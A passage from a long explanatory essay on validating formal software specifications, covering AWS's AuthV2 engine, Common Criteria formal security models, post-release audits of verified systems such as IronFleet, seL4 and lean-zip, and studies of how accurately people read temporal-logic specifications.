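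At a billion decisions per second, 10¹⁵ requests is about 12 days of traffic. If the requests were independent, finding no differences would show with 95% confidence that the true rate of differences was below about 3 in 10¹⁵, which could still mean one different decision roughly every four days. Real requests are far from independent, because programs repeat nearly the same request millions of times, and a policy that matters only at the end of the year might not appear at all. The result is still very strong evidence about what customers ordinarily do, much stronger than the generated tests could provide.

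### The old code as the standard

| Comparison | Differences | What AWS changed |
|---|---|---|
| Early specification with AuthV1 | 13 | The specification |
| AuthV2 with AuthV1 on real requests | 7 | The specification |
| Documentation with the engine | 2 | The documentation |

The last row comes from Barnett and colleagues, who wrote a program that followed AWS's public documentation and ran it on their 1,500 test cases. One of the two differences involved a deny statement that applies to everyone except the people it names. The documentation had not fully explained how such a statement affects users who also have a permissions boundary, a policy that caps what they can do. AWS now warns customers to avoid the combination.

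AWS kept the engine's existing behaviour in all 22 cases, which was reasonable for a replacement that customers were not supposed to notice. Rungta (2024), who worked on AuthV2, called it "absolutely critical" to avoid any effect on users. Keeping milliseconds made the specification slightly more complicated, but dropping them could have changed someone's access without warning.

However, a comparison with old code can't distinguish a feature from an old mistake. Suppose AuthV1 had ignored the last character of very long file names. A faithful specification would include that rule, the proof would guarantee that AuthV2 followed it, and shadow testing would report an error in any engine that handled the names properly. The mistake would come to light only if a reader expected different behavior or someone tried to prove a lemma that contradicted the rule. Chakarov and colleagues report no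 case in which they decided that AuthV1 was wrong. AuthV1 may have had few mistakes left after years of reviews and outside security testing, but their method was also not designed to find them.

The engine can also correctly evaluate a request that describes the situation badly. When a customer copied a snapshot, a saved image of a virtual disk, AWS's EC2 service sent the engine a request that identified only the new copy, not the original, so customers could not write a rule about which snapshots people were allowed to copy. In a 2025 talk that Kazuya transcribed, Kristen Haught of AWS said the company found the omission by analysing hundreds of millions of sampled authorization records a day. The proofs about AuthV2 could not have revealed it, because they start from the request the engine receives. AWS has since built a tool that generates these requests from each service's description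 of its operations, and it verifies that translation too.

### Changing behaviour on purpose

AWS decided to correct the snapshot rule, but the change would have stopped some existing policies from working. AWS's *Enhancing resource-level permissions for copying Amazon EBS snapshots* describes how the company identified the affected accounts, notified them, and let them keep the old rule temporarily. A test mode showed customers how their policies would work under the new rule. The final deadline was September 30, 2025, but customers who still needed the old rule could ask for an exception.

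An earlier correction took longer. A role is an identity that people or programs can take on, and AWS used to let a role take on itself even if the role's list of trusted parties didn't include it. AWS ended this for new roles in September 2022. Tenable's *IAM role trust update* explains that roles which had recently relied on the old behaviour could keep it until February 2023. AWS's *Announcing an update to IAM role trust policy behavior* shows that the company moved the deadline to June 2023, then replaced it with a gradual process based on what each role did. In April 2024, AWS was still helping customers find roles that used the old behaviour.

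Formal specifications can make such changes safer. McLaughlin gives the example of adding "or" to the policy language, so that customers can write shorter policies. A mistake in the new feature might change the meaning of policies that don't use it, and the language is too complex to test every case. Instead, the team can write a new specification and prove this:

For every request r and every set of policies P that doesn't use the new feature,

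New(P, r) = Old(P, r)

They then prove that the new code meets the new specification. In 2022 McLaughlin called this technique "proof evolution" and described tools for it that the team was still developing. Chakarov and colleagues say they have changed AuthV2 quickly and confidently since the launch, but they don't list the changes. They give more detail about optimisations, which don't change the specification. They made several during shadow testing, proved each one correct, and never saw one cause a different answer.

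At one stage, the proofs also delayed deployment by up to 14 days, because most changes to the code or tools broke at least one proof, even when the change was unrelated to that proof. The team rewrote the most fragile proofs so that the solver had less to work out. The number of fragile proof steps fell from 41 to 4, but the proofs for the part of the engine that handles text grew from 300 lines to 1,100.

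The same kind of theorem could help with a deliberate correction. The team would prove that the old and new answers differ only under a stated condition, such as when a role assumes itself without permission. AWS could then search customers' policies for every case that might meet the condition. For the role change, AWS relied on recent activity, which could miss a role that assumes itself only once a year.

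## Common Criteria: security models judged by outside evaluators

AWS staff judged their own specification of the access-control engine, but a company that wants a certificate at the highest levels of the Common Criteria has to convince outsiders that its specification is right. The company writes a mathematical model of its product's security rules and proves that the product, as modelled, obeys them. A licensed laboratory then examines the model and the proof, and a national authority decides whether to accept the laboratory's verdict.

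### How an evaluation works

The Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of hardware and software. Beckert, Bruns and Grebing, in *Mind the Gap*, write that it replaced separate European and American standards in 1999 and that 24 countries had recognised it by 2010.

Evaluators judge each product against its security target, a document that sets out the product's security objectives and detailed requirements. The developer can base the security target on a protection profile, a standard template for one kind of product, such as smart-card chips. Many of the detailed requirements come from a catalogue and leave some choices to the developer. For example, one requirement covers what happens when the security log is full, a case that a developer might have forgotten without the catalogue. The developer must choose whether the product ignores new events, prevents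 them or overwrites the oldest records.

The laboratory follows a published evaluation method, which atsec's *Developer intro to CC* (2024) describes as the minimum evaluators must do. Germany's certifying body is the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI).

There are seven evaluation assurance levels, from EAL1 to EAL7. A higher level means that the evaluators looked more closely, and the product isn't necessarily more secure. Heiser (2019), in *Formal Verification and seL4*, gives the example of Solaris 10, an operating system that reached EAL4+ against a profile meant for evaluations up to EAL3. The plus sign means that the evaluation included some requirements from higher levels. Heiser, a member of the seL4 team, summarises the top three levels like this:

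| Part of the evidence | EAL5 | EAL6 | EAL7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security requirements | Not evaluated | Formal | Formal |
| Functional specification | Semi-formal | Semi-formal | Formal |
| Design | Semi-formal | Semi-formal | Formal |
| Code | Informal | Informal | Informal |

The functional specification describes what the product's security functions do and how other software can call them. A semi-formal description usually uses a notation with some fixed rules, such as class diagrams. No level requires a proof about the code.

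### What the formal model has to show

The standard's name for the formal model requirement is ADV_SPM. BSI's *Guidelines for Developer Documentation according to Common Criteria Version 3.1* state that it does not apply from EAL1 to EAL5. At the levels above, version 3.1 of the standard, published in 2006, requires the developer to supply:

- a formal model, with explanatory text, that identifies the security policies it covers
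- a definition of "secure" and a proof that the modelled product can never reach an insecure state
- a demonstration that the functional specification is consistent with the model and complete with respect to it.

The third item has to be a formal proof only where the functional specification is itself formal. At EAL6 a structured argument is enough.

DCSSI's *Target of Evaluation's Security Policies Formal Modelling* (2008), a note from the French certifying body of the time, describes how the developer turns some of the product's security functions into formal "features" and some of its objectives into formal "properties", then proves that the features guarantee the properties. The developer can only argue in prose that the features match the real functions and that the properties match the real objectives. De Millo and colleagues had said in 1979 that this kind of step must be informal.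 Under Common Criteria, though, someone outside the project has to read and accept the argument.

### Two small models

Thumser (2006), in *Formal Specifications of Security Policy Models*, works through a complete example for an emergency power supply. Seven engines stand in a row, with a switch between each pair of neighbours. Switch 1 toggles engines 1 and 2, switch 2 toggles engines 2 and 3, and so on up to switch 6. All the engines start on, and the only insecure state is when every engine is off.

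A switch can lead from a secure state to the insecure one. For example, if only engines 1 and 2 are on, the state is secure, but pressing switch 1 turns everything off. The proof therefore needs a stronger invariant, which is that the number of running engines is always odd. It starts at seven, and each switch reverses two engines, so the number either changes by two or stays the same, and remains odd. Zero is even, so the engines can never all be off.

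The developer also has to show that the model contains no contradiction. Thumser builds the whole model from definitions added to a standard theory of finite sets. Such definitions can't introduce a contradiction, so the developer can cite existing literature on the theory's consistency.

Pressing switches 1, 3 and 5 leaves only engine 7 running. That state is secure under the model, but it would not be enough for a hospital that needs three engines.

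An invented model of memory protection is closer to what chip makers have to prove. The state records which application owns each page of memory and which applications can access it. The security rule is that an application can access only pages it owns. There are two operations:

- `grant(a, p)` gives application a access to page p, but only if a owns p.
- `transfer(p, b)` removes everyone's access to page p and makes b its owner.

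At the start nobody has access to anything, so the rule holds. `grant` adds one permission, and its check ensures the permission obeys the rule. After `transfer`, nobody has access to p, and nothing has changed for the other pages. Each operation therefore preserves the rule. If the developer had forgotten to remove the old owner's access during a transfer, the proof would have failed.

Suppose the functional specification also describes a `share` command that lets an owner give another application access. The proof is still valid, but only for a product without that command. An evaluator who compares the two lists of operations should notice the difference and reject the model. A second problem is harder to see. `transfer` doesn't erase the page, so b can use `grant` and then read whatever a left there. The model doesn't include the contents of pages, so the proof can't reveal this.

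### What evaluators can object to

An evaluator who notices the leftover data needs some authority to object to it. According to Thumser, the official evaluation method for version 3.1 contained no general guidance on formal models and referred laboratories to their national scheme. The *Addendum to CEM* from EURO-MILS, a project on systems that keep programs separate, also describes the method as incomplete and proposes tasks for the missing parts.

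Germany already had its own guidance in BSI's *Notes on Application and Interpretation (AIS)*, which include AIS 34, on evaluations above EAL5, and AIS 39, on developing and evaluating formal security models. Thumser, who worked at the German company T-Systems, reports that AIS 39 had proved useful in earlier evaluations.

DCSSI based its own procedure on AIS 34. The evaluator first studies the developer's formal method and tools, looking for known pitfalls such as ways to introduce a paradox by accident. The developer must give the evaluator access to the tools to test the machine proofs, and the evaluator checks any paper proofs by hand. The evaluator also examines every unproved assumption and looks for requirements outside the model that contradict it.

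These tasks would catch a faulty proof or a contradiction, but they don't show whether the developer modelled enough. Under version 3.1, the developer filled in a blank to say which policies the model would cover. Evaluators had no criterion for criticising that choice, as DCSSI points out, so a developer could have modelled one easy policy and passed.

France therefore kept a practice from the previous version. The evaluator writes an ideal list of properties for the model to cover and compares it with the developer's list, and the developer has to justify the gaps. Thumser thought that rules about information flow can always be modeled, and that a developer would need strong arguments for leaving out access control.

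The ideal list is the best feature of the French procedure, because it can expose missing requirements. An evaluator who wrote down "an application cannot read another's old data" before reading the memory model above would find the flaw quickly.

However, the certifying body can overrule the evaluator and accept less than the ideal. It may consider what it accepted in earlier evaluations, and even whether the modelling is worth the money to the developer, provided that the developer promises to do better next time. This is understandable, since developers would not use a scheme they couldn't afford, but it means that a certificate may reflect a negotiated minimum.

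### Certified products

INTEGRITY-178B, an operating-system kernel from Green Hills, reached EAL6+ in 2008. Evaluators judged it against the Separation Kernel Protection Profile, a template for kernels meant to keep programs apart. Klein and colleagues report that the formal work established an information-flow property. They object that the profile covers only data separation, which they call weaker than full functional correctness.

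They have a point, because a kernel could keep two programs' data apart and still lose messages or give a program the wrong result. But a functionally correct kernel can also fail to keep programs' data apart, as seL4's leaky scheduler showed. For a customer who mainly worries about one program spying on another, a proof of separation may be more useful than a proof that the kernel matches a long specification.

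Klein and colleagues also describe a certified embedded device with a 3,000-line separation kernel. Its verifiers proved data separation and seem to have modelled the implementation, but they did not do a machine-checked proof directly on the C code.

Smart cards provide two better-documented cases, both described by Beckert and colleagues. One is a virtual machine that runs Java programs on a card. The formal work consisted of four models, each a refinement of the one above:

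1. the security objectives
2. the security policy model
3. the functional specification and the high-level design
4. the low-level design

The last step was trivial, and most of the effort went into proving that the functional specification matched the policy model. The developers used all the formal methods required for EAL7, the top level, but the product was certified only at EAL4+, because EAL7 also requires a lot of other work, such as integration and penetration testing.

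The other case is Mondex, a card that stores electronic money. It passed at level E6 of the older European standard, which is comparable to EAL7. Jim Woodcock and colleagues wrote the specifications in Z, a mathematical notation, and did the proofs with pen and paper. Neither smart-card project examined the source code formally. Peter Schmitt and Isabel Tonin later wrote a new version of the Mondex software and proved it correct. They started from a public specification that differs from the one used in the certification, so their proof doesn't cover the code on the original cards.

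Heiser also lists ProvenCore, an operating system from Prove & Run, which reached EAL7 in 2019. Certificates at this level are rare for software. Beckert and colleagues found only three products out of more than a thousand at EAL6 or above in March 2010, and classed all three as hardware. They seem to have left out INTEGRITY-178B or treated it as hardware, perhaps because its evaluation included a particular processor board.

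### From the design to the code

The most common complaint about Common Criteria is that evaluators test the paperwork instead of the product. *CEM:2022* (2022), the current evaluation method, partly supports this complaint. Evaluators check that the developer has linked every part of the design to some part of the code, and vice versa. For software, they may accept that a source file belongs to a design module if its name and folder make this plausible. They look more closely at important parts, for example by reading the login code to see whether it does what the design describes.

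This can find a missing login check, but it is much less likely to find the kind of one-line slip that the seL4 proof uncovered. In a 2008 talk that Beckert and colleagues cite, Rance DeLong and John Rushby argued that the gap between the documents and the product grows as the assurance level rises. At higher levels, evaluators put more effort into abstract models, which are further from the code.

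Supporters of the standard reply that proving code correct is a separate activity that can complement an evaluation. Beckert and colleagues themselves say that the Common Criteria emphasizes validating the specification more than other certification schemes do. Developers must also publish the security target with the certificate, so customers can see what the evaluators were asked to check.

This reply is reasonable for invented specifications, because the evaluators at least have to consider whether the rules are the right ones. But the buyer of a product certified at EAL7 may well assume that somebody has proved something about its code.

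### Cost and incentives

In 2009 Klein and colleagues cited an industry rule of thumb of $10,000 per line of code for certification at EAL6. At that rate, certifying a kernel of seL4's size would cost $87 million, and they argued that it would give far less assurance than their proof. Ten years later, Heiser gave the rule of thumb as $1,000 per line for EAL6+, including design and implementation, and put seL4 at $400 per line.

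The two estimates differ by a factor of ten, and neither comes with supporting accounts. By the later figure, the certified kernel costs two and a half times as much as the proved one, a much smaller gap than the first figure suggests. The comparison is also uneven, because the $400 covers designing, building and verifying seL4 but not an outside evaluation. The seL4 team also had an interest in making their own method look cheap. Still, the certifying bodies agree that complete formal models take a lot of effort, and Beckert and colleagues cite the builders of the Java card as saying that formal verification was only a fraction of the work of getting a certificate.

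Heiser also criticises evaluators for concentrating on how the developer worked instead of on what the developer delivered. Heiser repeats Ross Anderson and Shailendra Fuloria's criticism that authorities rarely revoke a laboratory's licence, which could start a race to the bottom. Developers sign a contract with the laboratory that evaluates them, so a strict laboratory may lose business to a lenient one. This weakens the independence that makes outside evaluation attractive, though the certifying body provides some protection by reviewing the verdict.

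Heiser also notes that attackers regularly break into operating systems certified at EAL4, such as Windows 2000 and Red Hat Linux. That is a fair criticism of the lower levels, but it is weak evidence about formal models, which those levels don't require.

DCSSI defends the exercise by arguing that it proves the chosen security functions sufficient for the modelled objectives, detects inconsistencies and gives everyone a better understanding of the product. These benefits are plausible, but neither DCSSI nor Thumser reports how many mistakes evaluators have found in formal models, or how many they missed. Without figures like the seL4 team's counts of specification changes, it is hard to tell whether an outside evaluator finds more mistakes than a careful colleague would.

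### Where the requirement applies now

The United States largely withdrew from high-level evaluations. According to Heiser, a government project tried to reuse INTEGRITY-178B's certification on ordinary desktop computers. In March 2010 the National Security Agency concluded that this was infeasible because the hardware was too complex, and that the separation profile had limited relevance to such machines. The agency later withdrew its endorsement of the profile and stopped certifying products at EAL5 and above.

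In Europe, formal models remained in use mainly for smart cards. Joint Interpretation Library's *ADV_SPM.1 interpretation for [CC:2022] transition* (2024), which European certifying bodies agreed on, says that chips and Java Card platforms account for almost all certifications at EAL6 and EAL7 in the past 20 years.

The 2022 edition of the Common Criteria closed the loophole in version 3.1 by requiring a formal model of all the product's security functions. For complex products, this turned out to be too much work. The certifying bodies therefore adopted a temporary rule that lets developers of these products model only part of the security functionality, with a fixed minimum:

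| Product | What the formal model must cover |
|---|---|
| Chip | Memory protection and the loading of new code, if the chip has them |
| Java Card platform | The firewall that keeps applications' data apart |

The proofs must also cover the security objectives connected with these functions. This requirement might catch the leftover data in the memory model above, but only if the security target includes an objective about it.

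This is a sensible compromise because developers can't choose a trivial policy and evaluators don't have to argue about the minimum in each case. The drawback is that everything outside the minimum gets an ordinary evaluation without a formal model, unless the developer volunteers to model more. The certificate has to state one assurance level for the whole product and another for the modelled parts, so buyers can at least see which parts were modelled.

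The temporary rule is now part of the European Union's certification scheme. *Formal methods* (2025), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, records that the rule was adopted in December 2025. It lasts until the protection profiles have been rewritten to allow different assurance levels for different parts of a product. ISO/IEC's draft of the standard's next edition adds a formal definition of a security target with more than one assurance level.

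## Audits of verified systems: where the bugs were

Researchers who audit verified software after its release usually publish the mistakes they find, which makes their work easier to judge than a Common Criteria evaluation. The most detailed audit is by Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. They examined three research systems:

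- IronFleet's IronRSL, which keeps copies of an application on several machines.
- Verdi, which does the same job using Raft, a different method for getting machines to agree.
- Chapar, a key-value store that promises causal consistency. If a client can see a reply, it can also see the message that prompted it.

The auditors read the code and specifications for assumptions that might be false, then tested those assumptions. They also injected faults with a program that duplicated and reordered packets, interrupted disk writes and made the operating system return errors. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the other two. They also checked for bugs already known from unverified systems. They did not search for bugs in the operating system, the hardware or the core of the verifiers.

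"An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems" (Fonseca et al., 2017) reports 16 bugs. Most were in the shim layer, the unverified code that connects a verified program to the network, disk or operating system.

| System | Shim layer | Verification tools | Specification | Verified protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Verdi | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
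| Chapar | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 11 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

The auditors spent more than eight months on the study and looked specifically for mistakes in the protocols, but found none.

### Faults around the verified code

Verdi saves a snapshot of its data after every 1,000 events. The shim layer erased the old snapshot before it had safely written the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost data. If a temporary operating system error kept a restarting server from opening the snapshot file, the server treated the snapshot as missing and continued without its data. Verdi also used spaces and line breaks to separate commands, so a client could hide a second command inside the text of the first.

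Chapar's proof assumed a network that never loses or duplicates packets, but its shim layer sent updates by a method that allows both. Suppose a client sets a key to "A" and then to "B". If the network then delivers the packet containing "A" a second time, the server overwrites "B" with "A".

One of the 11 shim bugs could also count as a gap in the specification. A Verdi server crashed when it tried to help another server that was more than 500,000 requests behind, because a recursive function ran out of memory. Verdi's tools had generated that function from verified code, but the proof covered the function's result and not its memory use.

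Two of the tool bugs together let IronFleet's build accept code that had not been verified. IronFleet's download included a 64-bit copy of the solver Z3 with 32-bit libraries, so Z3 crashed when it started. The build tool read only the first part of Dafny's output and missed the crash message. It then reported success and compiled the code, even for a program that asserted something false. Developers can guard against this by regularly giving their tools a false claim and checking that they reject it.

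IronFleet had no shim bugs, and it also had the fewest unverified components of the three.

For comparison, Fonseca and colleagues also sampled a year of bug reports from four unverified systems, including two that use Raft. Of the 555 bugs, 12 were in the protocols, and every system had at least one protocol bug. Comparing the totals with those for the verified systems would be misleading, because most of the unverified systems are much larger and have many more users. But the protocol results are good evidence that verification prevents mistakes that experienced programmers still make. A verified protocol can violate its proved properties only if the code has a mistake and another mistake, in the specification or verifier, hides it.

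The proportions in the table are less reliable. They come from 16 bugs in three research prototypes and partly reflect where the auditors looked, and nobody knows how many bugs the auditors missed. A commercial product might have far fewer shim bugs, because customers would soon notice a server that loses data when it restarts.

### Duplicate requests in IronFleet

A client that gets no answer from IronRSL can't tell whether its request or the reply was lost, so it sends the request again. Suppose a counter is at 0 and a client asks to add 1. The servers do so, but the reply is lost and the client repeats the request. If the servers treat the copy as new, the counter goes to 2 instead of 1.

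IronRSL's code ignores duplicate requests, so each request takes effect exactly once. The specification required linearizability but did not require this, because the single machine it used for comparison could handle the same request more than once.

The auditors demonstrated the gap by changing seven lines of code to switch off duplicate handling, and the altered program still passed verification. The original program gave correct answers, but if a programmer had later broken duplicate handling by accident, verification would not have caught it.

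IronFleet's developers confirmed that the specification did not guarantee exactly-once execution, but they did not accept that this was a bug. They said they had already known about the omission, that their notion of linearizability did not include exactly-once execution, and that the application running on IronRSL could filter out duplicates itself. They added a comment to the source code explaining the omission.

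The disagreement is partly about what counts as a request. Adding 1 twice is correct if every packet that arrives is a separate request, but wrong if a request is something a client decides to do. The auditors have the better case, because programmers who use a library like this generally expect exactly-once execution and would not realise from the word "linearizability" that it was missing. It is also a little worrying that the developers said they knew about this behaviour, since a sceptical reader was supposed to be able to learn from the specification what the system guaranteed.

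Chapar had an undisputed specification bug in an example program. In the program, one client uploads a photo and then posts "Uploaded". A second client that sees the post should also be able to see the photo. The program was meant to check for the photo, but it checked for the post again, so the check always passed. The purpose of the check was obvious from the surrounding code, and the developers agreed to correct it.

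MIT's lecture notes on the study add two examples from FSCQ, a verified file system. Its specification for `fdatasync`, which forces a file's data onto the disk, did not match what some users expected. It also didn't specify which error code a failed operation should return.

### Breaking the code on purpose

Fonseca and colleagues tried two ways of finding gaps like IronFleet's. One was negative testing, in which a tool deliberately damages the code and runs the verifier again. If the damaged code still passes, the specification may not require whatever the tool removed.

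Their tool randomly altered part of a condition, prevented an update to some data, or removed a whole statement. A developer chose which functions to change and the maximum number of changes to each. The auditors ran it on three IronFleet functions, where it needed an average of 18, 377 and 8,015 attempts to produce code that no longer handled duplicates but still passed verification. Success was rare partly because the code has to agree with IronFleet's middle layer, so a change to one usually fails unless the tool happens to make a matching change to the other.

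These numbers show that the method can work, but the auditors already knew about the gap and which functions to try. A developer without that knowledge would have to test many more functions and examine every damaged version that passed. Some of these would be harmless, for example if the tool had removed an optimisation. Negative testing also can't find a requirement that both the code and the specification leave out. IronFleet, for example, has no crash-recovery code for the tool to remove.

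The other method was to prove a consequence of the specification. The auditors combined the specifications of IronRSL and a simple counter and proved that a single counter operation could leave the counter in any state. Almost anyone can see that this is wrong, and the proof required no random search. Fonseca and colleagues recommend that people who did not write the specification should write such tests.

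The auditors also built testing tools that detect 13 of the 16 bugs. They designed the tools after finding these bugs, so this result is weak evidence of how well the tools would find new ones.

A test can reintroduce real past bugs instead of random ones. *Do Unit Proofs Work?* (2025) reports an experiment that put 89 known memory-safety defects back into C code to test whether small proofs about individual parts of a program would catch them. The proofs took a median of 72 minutes each to develop and also exposed 19 previously unknown defects. Memory safety is an easier case than IronFleet's, since everyone agrees that a program shouldn't read or write outside its own data. A team that wrote its own specification would first need to collect past bugs that violated what users wanted.

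### Defects found in seL4 since 2009

According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, nobody has found a functional-correctness defect in seL4's verified code since the team finished the proof in 2009. The Foundation compares this record with that of CompCert, the verified C compiler. Researchers tested CompCert for about six CPU-years and found none of the middle-stage bugs they had found in every other compiler they tried. Fonseca and colleagues note that the researchers did find 11 bugs in CompCert overall.

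The seL4 record covers about 10,000 lines of code and more than 15 years of use, so it is strong evidence that the proof tools and the model of C are sound. It is much weaker evidence about the specification. For example, the leaks that the team found while proving secrecy would not count as functional-correctness defects. The seL4 Foundation says users may still expect things the proofs don't cover, and it tests verified code partly to check that the specification matches what the developers intended.

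People have found defects in every class of unverified code in the seL4 kernel. The proofs cover only some configurations, which are builds of seL4 for a particular processor and set of features. The table gives examples from the seL4 Foundation's release notes for versions 9.0.0 (2018), 13.0.0 (2024), 14.0.0 (2025) and 16.0.0 (2026).

| Fixed in | Problem | Where the fault lay |
|---|---|---|
| 9.0.0 | Meltdown and Spectre, processor flaws that can expose protected memory | Hardware |
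| 13.0.0 | Crash when sending an interrupt to a virtual processor | Unverified configuration |
| 14.0.0 | Crash caused by incorrect records of virtual processors | Unverified configuration |
| 16.0.0 | A malicious virtual machine and the program managing it could run their own code in the kernel | Unverified configuration |
| 16.0.0 | Crash during cache maintenance | Proof assumption; verified configurations affected |
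| 16.0.0 | One thread could overwrite a register value that another needed | Proof assumption; verified configurations affected |

The cache crash is the most serious of these for anyone relying on the proofs. A program can ask seL4 to do maintenance on the processor's cached copies of a piece of memory. On some 32-bit Arm configurations, the kernel did not check whether the program had already removed the page table that made this memory accessible. If the program had removed it, the processor raised a fault inside the kernel and the whole system crashed.

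Under the 2009 theorem, the kernel never crashes if the theorem's assumptions hold. One assumption was that cache operations work correctly, so the proof did not require the missing check. The bug was in every earlier version, even though the seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* describes cache handling as one of the low-level parts that people had thoroughly reviewed by hand.

The next release, 17.0.0, followed an audit of code that the proofs don't cover. In *seL4 News*, the seL4 Foundation thanks Anthropic for reporting a number of the problems fixed in that release.

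### A program that AI wrote and proved

Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a file-compression program, in Lean and proved it correct. One of the main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the same data. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a post on kirancodes.me, describes a test of the program in April 2026. The blogger used a Claude agent for the testing, and first removed the theorems and documentation so that the agent would not assume the code was free of bugs and give up. The agent then ran the program about 105 million times on generated inputs.

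The audit found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found two bugs elsewhere. One was in Lean's runtime, which every Lean program uses. To store n bytes of data, the runtime reserved 24 + n bytes. A 156-byte file could specify a data size of 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes. Adding 24 to that number wraps it round to 23, so the runtime reserved 23 bytes and then tried to read far more data into them. The proofs had assumed that the runtime was correct.

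The other bug was in lean-zip's archive reader, which no theorems covered. The reader accepted a file's stated size without checking it, so a tiny file could make it run out of memory and crash.

These results fit the pattern of the 2017 audit, but they are weak evidence about lean-zip's specification. The tests mainly looked for crashes and memory errors, which are bugs under any specification. The theorem that decompression returns the original data would also hold for a program that never compressed anything. Lean-zip has other proofs about its compression format, but this kind of testing could not show whether the properties they establish are strong enough.

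Proofs about compiled code rely on fewer unverified parts. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and, in doing so, found bugs that people had missed for years.

### When there is a standard to consult

*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and hpke-rs, two cryptographic libraries from the company Cryspen. Nine were in unverified code. One of these was a byte-order error that caused real decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. Kobeissi mainly objects that users could not easily tell which code had been verified. Cryspen had advertised libcrux as offering "the highest level of assurance", according to Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026).

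Cryspen replied in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code. Kobeissi's company, Symbolic Software, disputed this in *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026), which uses the name CE Labs for Cryspen.

Two of the vulnerabilities violated FIPS 204, a published American standard for digital signatures, which anyone can compare with the code. IronFleet's auditors had no such document, and they write that the gap in IronFleet's specification was not obvious to them at first. It helped that IronRSL's code did more than its specification required, and that the auditors knew similar libraries usually guarantee exactly-once execution. Someone auditing a new kind of system might have neither clue, so the count of two specification bugs among the 16 may well be too low.

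## Experiments on reading and writing specifications

Many of the projects described so far depend on someone spotting errors in a specification by reading it, which even IronFleet's auditors found difficult. Researchers have tested how well people do this, mostly using temporal logics, notations for stating when things must happen.

### Checking a robot's rules

In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 adults to check specifications for a blue robot playing capture the flag on a grid. The robot had to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding red robots, which never moved. Each participant saw 30 starting positions, each with a specification in signal temporal logic, and judged whether every plan that met the specification would win. If not, they chose between two explanations: no plan could meet the specification, or some plans that met it could lose. Participants first practised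 with feedback, and they earned money for correct answers.

Here is an invented item of the same kind:

```
F[0,20] (at flag)  ∧  F[0,20] (at home)  ∧  G[0,20] ¬(at red)
```

`F[0,20]` means "at some time from 0 to 20", and `G[0,20]` means "at every time from 0 to 20". The specification doesn't guarantee a win. The robot can meet all three conditions by fetching the flag and returning home, which wins, but it can also meet them by walking to the flag and staying there, because it was already at home at time 0.

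Participants got 45% of the answers right on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants tended to answer "valid", so they were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that let the robot lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. A reader who did that with the item above would wrongly approve it, which is the more dangerous kind of error for a reviewer, whose job is to find bad specifications.

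Familiarity with formal methods helped only a little. The 13 participants who had it varied widely in their scores, and were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong. Neither translating the formulas into indented English nor drawing them as decision trees made a significant difference to accuracy, although participants preferred the English. Unfamiliar symbols therefore can't have been the whole problem. Siu and colleagues also found 25 papers that claimed people could interpret such specifications, and none had tested the claim on anyone but its authors.

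The same paper summarises earlier studies of Z, which describes a state and the operations on it and is therefore closer to the specifications of seL4 and IronKV. Vinter found that computer scientists trained in Z often fell back on habits from everyday language, especially when a formula mentioned familiar things. Years of experience predicted their accuracy better than the type of training did. Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer tested students in a specification course, who were right 89% of the time about the meaning of symbols, 79% about logical implications and 63% about incomplete operations. Of these, incomplete operations are probably the closest to the omissions that a reviewer has to find.

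### Translating to and from English

In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied linear temporal logic (LTL), which describes sequences of states. Two of them had attended a talk where the speaker made a mistake while introducing LTL, and neither the speaker nor the rest of the audience seemed to notice. The researchers first had 90 students write questions and answer one another's, which produced a pool of difficult questions. Three later groups translated formulas into English and English into formulas.

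| Participants | Wrong when reading LTL | Wrong when writing LTL |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students (2021) | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers (2021) | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students (2022) | 24% | 47% |

One item asked for a formula meaning that a red light is on in exactly one state, not necessarily the first. A common wrong answer was:

```
eventually (Red and after (always (not Red)))
```

`after` refers to the next state, so this formula requires the light to be on at some point and off from then on. Suppose the light goes on, off, on, and then stays off. The formula is true because of the second time the light is on, but the light has been on twice. People who gave this answer seem to have assumed that `eventually` picks out the first time the light is on. A correct version is:

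```
(eventually Red) and always (Red => after (always (not Red)))
```

Twelve students in the first of these groups, three in the last and two formal-methods researchers made this mistake.

The most common error in writing was to leave out `always`, which makes the specification too weak. For example, `Red => Green` applies only to the first state, although it looks like a rule that the green light is on whenever the red one is. The formula `x until y` requires y to happen eventually, but half of the 2021 students and nine of the eleven in 2022 thought it allowed y never to happen.

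Siu and colleagues reanalysed data from another of Greenman's tasks, in which participants judged whether a given sequence satisfied a formula. Accuracy was higher than in the robot experiment, which is unsurprising because these participants had LTL training and only two answers to choose from. But participants again had more trouble recognising a mismatch than a match.

Most of these participants were seeing the formulas for the first time, without tools or responsibility for a real system. Someone who has worked with a specification for years should do better, although an author who expects it to be right might be even more inclined to approve it. The experiments also don't cover specifications written as ordinary programs, such as ShardStore's hash map, which may be much easier to read. Still, they suggest that expert review alone is not strong evidence that a specification is right.

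### Asking about examples

Siu and colleagues recommended showing people sample runs next to a formula, or having them choose between several specifications instead of approving one. In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to improve people's accuracy with active learning, a standard teaching method. The title suggests that people still had difficulty.

*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) describes a newer method in which the user only labels example sequences as acceptable or not and doesn't have to read a formula. For a delivery robot, the user might accept picking up a parcel and then delivering it, but reject doing both at the same moment. The program discards every formula that conflicts with these answers. It then finds a sequence that one remaining formula allows and another forbids, and asks the user to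 label it.

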